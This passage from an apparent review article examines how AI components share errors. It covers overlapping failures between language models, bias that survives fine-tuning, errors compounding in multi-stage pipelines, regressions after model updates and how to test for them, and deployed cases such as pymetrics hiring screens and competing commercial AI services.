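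| Second agent's model | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Odds ratio | Second agent succeeds when first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 14.6% | 36.3% | 784 | 8% |
| Ministral, a smaller model from Mistral | 19.9% | 38.2% | 131 | 3% |
| Gemma, from Google | 14.0% | 33.1% | 107 | 13% |

Changing the model greatly reduced the odds ratio. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable further difference, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that it would. They compared only one replacement from each vendor, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general. The table also shows that a weak backup can be of little use even when its odds ratio is low. Ministral had a much lower odds ratio with Mistral Small than a second copy of Mistral Small had, but it failed so often that it succeeded on only 3% of the tasks that the first agent failed.

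Joint failures in this test may also occur because a bad handover spoils the second agent's work. In a smaller test with xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the second agent, again Mistral Small, failed on 6% of tasks, compared with 37% in the main test. This suggests that many of its failures in the main test began with poor work by the first agent.

A separate test without a handover is therefore a better guide to shared errors. When two agents both ran Mistral Small, they failed together on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. That figure fell to about 62% when one agent switched to Ministral and 64% when it switched to Gemma. Sharing a model increased the overlap, but agents with different models still shared most of their failures.

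### Accuracy and independence

A firm can reduce joint errors by choosing components that make fewer mistakes or components whose mistakes overlap less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the two effects by having 15 language models judge the same claims. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim, which equals:

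p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The part before the plus sign is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the rest comes from correlation.

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3. Both will accept the same 3.7% of false claims. Independent errors would account for 1 percentage point of that, and the correlation adds the other 2.7. Halving ρ reduces the total to about 2.4%. Halving both error rates with ρ unchanged reduces it to about 1.7%, because lower error rates reduce both parts.

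The same pattern appeared in the experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its yes-or-no answer. One type of probe reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, mainly because the probes made fewer mistakes individually. The part expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

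Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation but did little to reduce joint errors. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs and datasets, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A buyer would therefore learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking that the models belong to different families.

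A firm can sometimes find shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a model that accepts both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72 is wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. It misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

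### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Most of these chance levels assume, unrealistically, that every question is equally hard or that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose each question has three wrong answers, and independent models that get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. When two of these models are both wrong, they would give the same answer 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 33% if the three answers were equally likely. One especially common wrong answer per question could therefore explain much of the 60% agreement on the Stanford leaderboard.

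*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) used data from the same two leaderboards to test the effect of question difficulty. It compared a statistical model in which all questions were equally hard with one that gave each question its own difficulty. Under the second model, the excess correlation between language models was much weaker and sometimes reversed.

This is a serious objection to attributing every excess over chance to shared parts. But the adjustment can remove too much, because it estimates difficulty from the same language models' answers. If every model learned the same false fact from the same website, a question about it would look hard. To distinguish difficult questions from errors learned from a shared source, researchers would need a separate measure of difficulty, such as how often people get the question wrong.

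*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 language models on 224 programming problems. To control for difficulty, it separated ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Programs failed together more often than expected by chance in both groups, and the excess was larger for edge cases. Difficulty therefore affects how often programs fail together, but separating the inputs only partly controls for it, because ordinary inputs also vary in difficulty.

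Programs shared more failures when the same language model wrote them. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing how the program was requested made almost no difference, so a firm that varies only its instructions to one model gets little protection against shared failures.

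Mislabelled questions can also inflate the measured agreement between models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share an error. This affects accurate models most because they make fewer real errors. Suppose a test has 30 mislabelled questions, and two models give the true answer to all of them. If two weak models both get another 300 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to half of those, they appear to agree on 55% of their joint errors. If two strong models both get only 50 other questions wrong, and again agree on half, the figure is 69%. Mislabelling could therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

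In general, mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain most of the overlap in errors. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 even on a carefully written set of statements with almost no labelling mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored their agents with code, which makes such mistakes less likely.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) checked an answer key directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and collected 2.5 million answers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Different models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers corrected for a general tendency to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones.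 This correction also removes the effect of subtracting the same true value from every estimate, so the result is stronger than Spiro's.

Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families in this test. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around its average for the question, but that average was often far from the truth. Averaging the answers of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

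The evidence suggests that hard inputs cause much of the overlap in errors between different models, and that products sharing a model have even more errors in common. Switching one product to another model can reduce the errors that come from sharing. For inputs that are hard for every model, a firm needs a person to check the result or better information, such as a clearer scan from the customer when a document is blurred.

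### Vision, speech and scoring

There is some direct evidence that scoring components make the same errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues (2026) that used three different kinds of conventional machine-learning models to detect network intrusions and predict which patients would return to hospital. The models erred together about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so overlapping errors are not unique to language models. The census and loan experiments by Bommasani and colleagues also support the concern that scoring models trained on shared data fail the same people.

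The effect could be much larger or smaller in a real product. Language models often learn from overlapping public text, whereas two banks may train fraud models on their own customers' payments. But if both banks buy the same outside data or the same finished model, they lose much of that separation.

The celebrity photograph results are a reason not to assume that a shared foundation model always makes the errors of vision components overlap more. Two doorbells that use adapted versions of the same large vision model might share fewer errors than two whose models were trained separately on the same small collection of pictures. The test covered only earrings and necklaces, so it does not show which approach is safer for doorbells.

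None of these experiments tested speech recognition. Background noise probably makes some recordings hard for every recogniser, but the language-model results give no reliable estimate of how often two recognisers would fail together. Most of the language models tested were small or are now old. Newer models may make fewer errors overall but share a larger proportion of them.

A firm that compares two recognisers' errors on its own recordings may need a large sample. If each got 2% of recordings wrong and their errors were independent, both would fail on about four recordings in 10,000. A test with 1,000 recordings could reveal a large overlap but would be too small to confirm that the errors were independent.

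## Experiments on how upstream faults and updates reach downstream products

To learn how errors reach a product, researchers change something upstream, such as a training set or a model version, and measure the effect downstream. Comparing finished systems can show that they share errors, but not how the errors got there. A fault can enter through the pretrained model that a developer adapts, a wrong output passed from one component to the next, or an update to a component that the rest of the product relies on.

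### Flaws that survive adaptation

Developers often start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether flaws survive this process. They trained a model to judge age from photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. The model became more likely to call men old and women young, and it kept this bias after the researchers retrained its final layer on a balanced set of photographs.

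Flaws that models learn from standard datasets can survive fine-tuning too. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a widely used image collection, associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such models on a second collection that had no tennis ball category. Adding a yellow circle to a picture still affected the fine-tuned models' answers, but not those of models trained only on the second collection.

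Fine-tuning changes a model only in ways that improve its results on the new examples. If none of them contains a yellow circle, the training is unlikely to change how the model responds to one. Salman and colleagues also found that deliberately planted flaws can survive fine-tuning, but that retraining every layer on data chosen to counteract the flaws removed them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) likewise found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited bias, often with little loss of performance. The developer has to know about the flaw to choose the right data.

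Firms often adapt a hosted model only by writing instructions, which leave its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sentences that mentioned two occupations and contained "he" or "she". For each occupation, they compared how often a model took "he" and "she" to mean the person in that job. They measured this difference first from the model's raw word predictions and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions with a few worked examples.

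| Model | Average gender difference, raw predictions | Average gender difference, prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |

The correlation between raw and prompted bias across occupations was at least 0.94 for every model, so prompting largely preserved the pattern of bias. It could still have changed the size, because the correlation would be 1 even if prompting halved the bias for every occupation. In the table, prompting roughly halved the average bias for Llama 3 70B and barely changed it for Falcon.

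With Llama 3 8B, almost all the improvement came from sentences in which only one occupation made sense. The average difference on those sentences fell from 27.7% to 5.6%, but it stayed at about 46% on ambiguous ones. A product that uses a model to fill in missing facts may therefore inherit more bias than one that uses it to find facts stated in a document. None of the instructions that Sivakumar and colleagues tried as a remedy worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

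A general bias score for a pretrained model is a poor guide to the bias of a particular product. *From Global to Local* (2025) made 28 comparisons between bias in CLIP vision models and bias in systems built on them, and reported difficulty finding strong correlations. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of language models found little connection between bias before and after adaptation partly because they measured it differently at each stage. The type of adaptation probably also matters, because training new layers can change a system more than adding an instruction.

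Fine-tuning can also create flaws. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) followed a model through its training. Misleading cues changed 5.3% of the answers the model otherwise got right before its developers trained it on example answers, and 57.7% afterward. A test of the original model would have missed most of this problem. In tests of 231 models, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that resistance to inputs altered to fool a model first improved and then declined as fine-tuning continued.

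Even a well-intended upstream choice can limit what a downstream developer can achieve. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to distinguish water birds from land birds in photographs. Water birds usually appear over water, so a model can learn to rely on the background, which is an unreliable clue. During training, the researchers penalised some of the models for treating pictures with different backgrounds differently. They varied the strength of the penalty and used three definitions of fairness. They then retrained the final layer of each model with a second penalty, producing more than 10,000 models.

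The stronger the first penalty, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness available to the downstream developer. The upstream definition of fairness also mattered more than the downstream one. A downstream developer could undo the upstream constraint, but only by giving up something else, such as accuracy. Hopkins and colleagues do not treat this as a reason to ignore fairness upstream, since ignoring it also has downstream effects. Retraining every layer might have given the downstream developer more freedom, as it did in the experiments by Salman and colleagues.

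A developer can check for inherited flaws before release by testing the finished product end to end with pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. For example, a recruitment firm could submit the same CV with "he" and then with "she". Setting aside part of the fine-tuning data for testing is not enough, because the test will lack any feature that the data lacks.

### Errors in a chain

If five components work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, how often all five are right depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, all five are right on about 90% of inputs (0.98⁵ = 0.904). In the worst case, where no two components fail on the same input, all five are right on 90%. If they all fail on the same inputs, the figure is 98%. Overlapping errors therefore make a chain more reliable, although they also make a backup component less useful.

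The final answer can be right even if one of the stages made a mistake, because a later stage may correct it. Let *e* be the share of inputs that are wrong when they reach a stage, and *c* the share of those errors that the stage corrects. If the stage also spoils 2% of the inputs that were right, the share wrong afterwards is:

e(1 − c) + 0.02(1 − e)

| Number of stages | Final answers right if no errors are corrected | Final answers right if each later stage corrects half |
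|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 33 | 51% | 96% |

With correction, accuracy levels off at about 96%, where each stage corrects as many errors as it adds. Without correction, it keeps falling.

Chains as long as the one in the last row may already exist. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns questions in ordinary English into database queries and makes an average of 33 language model calls per question. Tursio passed all its tests with the model it was built on, so its calls cannot behave like 33 stages that are each 98% reliable, with no errors corrected along the way. The calls probably make fewer errors than that, and some may run in parallel or have little effect on the answer.

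A later stage can correct an error if it has information that the earlier stage lacked. An invoice system, for example, can catch a misread digit by adding up the items and comparing the sum with the invoice's total. Without such a check, a later stage can amplify the error. If the text reader misses the decimal point in £120.00, a payment system may treat the bill as £12,000 and freeze the account. When Tripathi and colleagues switched Tursio to a newer model, the model sometimes put its answer in the wrong format. The next program could not read those answers, so a query could fail even when the answer's content was correct.

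That kind of failure is at least visible. If the model instead chose the wrong column from the right database, the user might receive a plausible but false answer. It can be hard to work backwards from such an answer because different inputs can lead to the same output, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*.

An end-to-end test can reveal these faults if the testers know the correct final answers and save the output of every stage. When an answer is wrong, they can replace one stage's output with the correct value and run the remaining stages again. If the final answer is then right, the error entered at that stage. Testing each component separately can miss faults in the connections, such as one component writing dates with the day first and the next reading them with the month first.

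### Explanations that pass through several firms

Rejected job applicants may want to know what they could change to get a better result. An employer whose hiring tool relies on several suppliers may have to combine an explanation from each. Hopkins and colleagues studied how much accuracy this loses. They used explanations that estimate how much a small change in each input would change the output, and combined them by multiplying the estimates along the chain.

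For example, suppose a supplier reports that an extra year of experience raises an applicant's quality score by 4 points, and the hiring tool's maker reports that each of those points raises the final score by 0.5. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that each extra year raises the final score by 2 points. If both estimates are 10% too high, the combined one is 21% too high (1.1² = 1.21). With five such estimates, it would be 61% too high. Errors in different directions would partly cancel.

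Hopkins and colleagues proved that the error in a combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They also simulated chains of small neural networks, including some in which several suppliers fed each component. As the chains grew longer and wider, the combined explanations became less like explanations made with access to the whole system. Applicants who followed the combined explanations would also have needed to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

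The simulations used artificial data, so they do not show how large the effect is in real hiring software. But they suggest a useful pre-release test. The employer or vendor could change one detail in a sample application, run it through the whole chain and compare the result with what the combined explanation predicted. Doing this for every applicant would take a lot of computation, because a single explanation can require hundreds or thousands of queries.

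### Updates that change which answers are wrong

Suppose an update raises a component's accuracy from 90% to 92%, but 3% of inputs flip from right to wrong. Another 5% must then flip from wrong to right. For 1,000 inputs, the results are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the component reads forms, and the firm has learned that most of its errors are on handwritten ones. Staff check those forms and catch 80 of the old version's 100 errors, so 20 get through. The new version makes 80 errors. Fifty of them are errors the old version also made, and staff catch 40 of those. The other 30 are new errors on typed forms, which nobody checks. So 40 errors get through, twice as many as before, even though the new version is more accurate.

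The update would still help a firm that did no checking, since its errors would fall from 100 to 80. With these numbers, a firm's product gets worse if its checks catch more than 40% of the old errors and none of the new ones. The firms that have adapted most carefully to a component's weaknesses can therefore be hurt most when those weaknesses change.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) demonstrated this effect with people. Workers labelled objects with help from an AI adviser that was initially right 80% of the time. They could accept its advice or do the work themselves, which was always accurate but carried a cost. As they worked, they learned where the adviser tended to fail. When an update made the adviser more accurate but changed where it failed, the team performed worse than it would have with no update. The team did better when an update improved accuracy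 without introducing unfamiliar errors.

Software can depend on old behaviour in the same way. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) gives the example of a financial services team that builds a blacklist expecting a text reader to detect certain names. A new text reader could be better overall but miss some of those names. In 2021, researchers in computer vision and language processing began measuring such changes from right to wrong, called "negative flips". *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that they are most likely when an update adds new categories, such as a label for exchanges in an email sorter.

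### Regressions in recent language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of several open-weight language models. Most of the updates raised average accuracy, but every new version got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old right answers lost |
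|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School maths | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School maths | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +2.2 | 10.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice questions | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder maths | +1.8 | 55.2% |

In the form reader example, the update lost 3.3% of the old version's right answers (30 of 900), which is mild by comparison. The last two rows need more caution because the old models got most of those questions wrong, and some of their right answers were probably lucky guesses that a new version could easily lose. All the models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters.

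Sheng and Lu looked for a signal, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, that could identify the inputs affected by an update while the product is running. No signal worked best for every task and update, so a firm cannot rely on the new model's confidence to identify which answers have got worse.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked models the same 2,000 questions ten times each to separate real changes from luck. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but the model became reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. The update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 raised accuracy by 2.8 points. That model became reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%, with the greatest losses in law.

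The evidence is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Cacioli randomly shuffled the old and new results to see how many declines chance could produce, and the actual number of declines was above that range for Llama but not for Qwen. A law firm and an engineering firm could still reasonably reach opposite verdicts on either update, because performance improved in some subjects and declined in others.

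When newer models replaced GPT-4-32k in Tursio's product and the instructions stayed the same, the share of tests it passed fell from 100% to 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models misread some requests for sorting or grouping, and GPT-4.1 often needed explicit instructions where the old model had inferred what to do. After Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The original 100% came partly from years of adjustment to one model, so the drop does not show that the newer models were worse in general.

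A change in a model's output format can look like a loss of ability. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Extra text around a correct program can stop it from running, so the drop alone does not prove that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. A product that ran the code automatically would have failed whether the cause was extra text or worse code.

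### Testing an update before release

The main protection against a bad update is a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs that the developer runs through both the old and new versions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning it whenever the model, the instructions or the document ranking method changes, and after major changes to the documents.

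One simple measure is the share of inputs for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome, which *RADE* (2026) writes as:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the old version's type of outcome for input x, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person, and gₜ₊₁(x) is the new version's. If an update's only effect is that a form reader sends staff 5% of forms that it used to read itself, D is 5%. The measure does not distinguish improvements from losses, but the developer can use it to find inputs to inspect. It does not detect changes in the answers themselves. If both versions in the form-reading example answered every form, D would be zero, even though 30 answers in 1,000 got worse and 50 got better. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers for correctness as well.

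The regression set needs many inputs that the old version handles correctly. An update cannot do worse on an input that the old version always got wrong, so a set made only of known weaknesses would make almost any update look good. In Cacioli's Llama test, the new model did reliably worse on 105 of the 187 questions that the old model usually got right, and on none of those it usually got wrong.

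If 3% of all inputs are negative flips, a random set of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only one input in 1,000 is a negative flip, the developer needs about 3,000 inputs for the same chance. Running each input once is also unreliable when a model's answers vary between runs. In the Llama test, single runs missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they found were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for fairly consistent scores.

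*Test Before You Deploy* recommends separate pass marks for different risks, so that better writing cannot hide a failure in billing or security. The paper includes a small manual trial that used 25 prompts to compare versions of Anthropic's Claude. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but tasks that required a strict output format changed more, a difference that a firm could have missed by looking only at average correctness.

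A fixed set can also become outdated as customers start asking different things, so *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. Tripathi and colleagues built a fresh set of 110 questions from real use, including variations on earlier failures and questions that left out important details.

Pinned versions allow these comparisons by keeping the old component available while the developer tests the new one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that must replace its hosted models about once a year and uses the old model as the benchmark for its successor. A developer who calls an alias may be unable to test a change before it takes effect. The best option then is to run the regression set regularly, in line with the continuous monitoring that *You've Changed* (2025) suggests, and to keep a fallback in case the results get worse.

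Developers also need to record which version of each part produced each answer. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a document search whose answers get worse over two weeks, during which its index, safety filter and instructions all change. Response times and error counts look normal. Without version records, the team would have to guess which change to reverse.

Few open-source developers appear to test replacements this thoroughly. Among the code changes that Kim matched to retired models, 4.5% had messages that mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% added a line of code that checked results. Some developers probably ran tests without mentioning them, but most of the changes just replaced the old model's name with the new one.

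## Studies of deployed systems in hiring, commercial services, hospitals and policing

Laboratory tests can show that two systems share errors, but researchers need records from systems in use to learn how often the same person encounters both. Some studies have checked whether several products fail on the same people or test inputs. Others have checked whether one product works equally well at different sites.

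### One hiring vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to follow people. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from people chosen at random from the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications get no recommendation.

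Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections. They couldn't see what the employers did next, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many for staff to read.

The models differ between positions but use much of the same information. Twelve of the games are common to every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone plays badly because of a headache, those results could be used in every application they make during that time. Forty-two models each served more than one company. An applicant rejected by one of those companies was certain to be rejected by the others for any position that used the same model, although very few people applied to two companies that shared one.

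### Rejection compared with chance

Some people would be unlucky everywhere even if every position judged them independently. To estimate how many, the researchers used the share of applicants that each position recommends, written *s*. The probability that *k* independent positions all reject their applicants is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

To get the baseline for systemic rejection, they calculated this for the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results across people who had made the same number of applications.

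The observed share of applicants who got no recommendation was above the baseline for every number of applications tested. It was 10% among people who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would be 3% and 0.02%.

The figure for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The 0.02% expected by chance is also sensitive to the rejection rate. If people who applied ten times tended to choose positions that rejected 60% of applicants, chance alone would leave 0.6% of them with no recommendation.

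Rejection "everywhere" here means that a person was rejected for every position they applied to that used pymetrics. About 84% of applicants in the data applied to only one such position. The records don't include their applications to other employers, so some people who got no recommendation may have found a job elsewhere.

### Why excess rejection is not the same as error

Applicants differ in ways that employers may have good reason to care about, and these differences can push systemic rejection above the baseline. Suppose half of all applicants lack a skill that every employer wants. Each employer rejects 60% of applicants without the skill and 20% of those with it, so it rejects 40% overall. The employers otherwise decide independently.

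| Number of applications | Rejected by all, according to the baseline | Rejected by all, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Systemic rejection is more than twice the baseline after four applications and almost 30 times after ten, even though the employers share no software and may have made no mistakes. The reasoning is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs that fail together on hard inputs. An excess over the baseline shows that decisions are correlated, but not that they are wrong.

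Bommasani and colleagues argue that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. They compare their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of those companies probably used screening software, but not all from the same vendor. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment was close to the baseline. For example, 28.9% of fictitious applicants with four applications heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences from the baseline were no larger than chance would produce.

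This is a weak comparison because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing to each employer. That removes most of the differences in skill and experience that make real applicants' results correlate. The experiment also rarely sent the same résumé to two positions. Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as one person if they matched on name, race, sex and several other characteristics, but other details could differ. If all 108 companies had used one vendor's résumé filter, the results might still have looked nearly independent, because it would have had little to distinguish one applicant from another.

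A better comparison would put the same real applicants through several vendors' systems. If people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere did much better with other vendors, pymetrics' shared games or methods would be the likely cause of the rejections. To learn whether the rejections were mistakes, researchers would also need evidence of how well those people could do the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted performance at work.

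The study is still strong evidence that people receive the same result repeatedly when one vendor screens them. Repeated rejection matters even if each decision is defensible, because long unemployment can damage health and make later employers less willing to hire. Pymetrics also has more reason to check its games, since one poor measurement can affect several applications.

### Racial disparities hidden in the totals

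US regulators use a "four-fifths" rule to decide when differences between groups deserve attention. A selection process has an adverse impact on a group if it selects members of that group at less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80%. But totals can hide differences between positions that cancel out. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. One job's model recommends 70 of the White applicants and 40 of the Black applicants, and the other does the reverse. Each group gets 110 recommendations in total, although both models fail the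 rule.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, which is the approach in the US guidelines for a single employer. They included positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
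| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Without the correction, the figure for positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6% instead of 10.6%.

These figures are more informative about harm than the systemic rejection rates, because calculating them doesn't require assuming that decisions are independent. They don't prove that any employer broke the law, because legality also depends on whether the test serves a business need and whether a less discriminatory test was available. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race, so the researchers expect they missed some affected people and positions.

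The disparities arose even though the games don't ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. An auditor who pooled the vendor's results across positions would have missed almost all of these disparities. Bommasani and colleagues note that official guidance on New York City's hiring-algorithm law appears to recommend this kind of pooling. Audits by position would also help the vendor decide which positions to address first, since 23% of them accounted for 80% of the Black applications exposed to adverse impact.

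### How many applications would be enough

Real records show only what happened at the positions a person applied for. Because an algorithm gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, the researchers could also find out what would have happened at other positions. They sampled 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run 495 models on their data, which produced usable results for 939 people.

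The person with the fewest recommendations got 52, from 11% of the models, so none of the 939 people in the sample was rejected by every model. This suggests that systemic rejection depends partly on where people apply.

Applying to 495 positions is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a smaller search. For each person, they collected all the models that had screened anyone who shared a model with that person. This raised the average number of models available per person from 1.23 to 145. When they drew models at random from each person's collection, it took 25 models for systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

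The figure of 25 applications is an average for the whole sample, and some people would need many more. If the person with only 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, they would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter considers, so 25 applications don't guarantee an interview. In the real data, only 19 people applied to 20 or more positions.

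The simulation doesn't show whether the rejections were mistakes either. An applicant who suits warehouse work may get recommendations from models for warehouse jobs and still deserve rejection from the bank jobs they applied for. But the simulation does weaken the idea that people rejected everywhere they applied are poor candidates for any job.

### Commercial services that fail on the same inputs

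An earlier study by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared how competing companies' commercial services handled individual inputs. It used a record from 2020 to 2022 in which three companies' services had processed the same test inputs for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The providers included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Baidu.

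The table shows four of the eleven tests. The column for independent errors multiplies the three services' error rates.

| Test | Most accurate service wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Food-delivery reviews | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

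In all four tests, more than half of the best service's errors were on inputs that the other two also got wrong. A developer who kept both rivals as backups could therefore have corrected fewer than half of those errors, even with a perfect way to tell which answer was right. The overlap was smaller in some other tests. In one speech test, the best service was wrong on 1.5% of recordings, and all three were wrong on only 0.2%.

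Toups and colleagues also checked whether improvements helped with the inputs that every service had got wrong. Amazon's service improved between 2020 and 2021, making a net 303 fewer errors on the food-delivery reviews. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had misjudged, but it began to misjudge 78 others that both rivals were already getting wrong, so the number that all three misjudged did not change.

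The pattern was similar whenever a service improved by at least half a percentage point. On average, inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. The updates still helped customers who used only that service, but did much less for people whom no service could handle, such as someone whose speech every recogniser misunderstood.

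One likely reason is that errors on inputs that every service misclassifies are harder to fix. In one set of face photographs, ten people had labelled the emotion in each picture. The more the labellers disagreed about a photograph, the more likely all three services were to misclassify it. But the services shared more failures than expected by chance even when all or most of the labellers agreed, so ambiguity explains only part of the overlap.

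Toups and colleagues also tried a simple model in which inputs were either easy or hard. The model matched the observed results only if about a quarter of inputs were roughly three and a half times as likely as average to cause an error. They knew too little about the services to tell whether such inputs were inherently hard or were hard because the companies had trained their systems on similar data.

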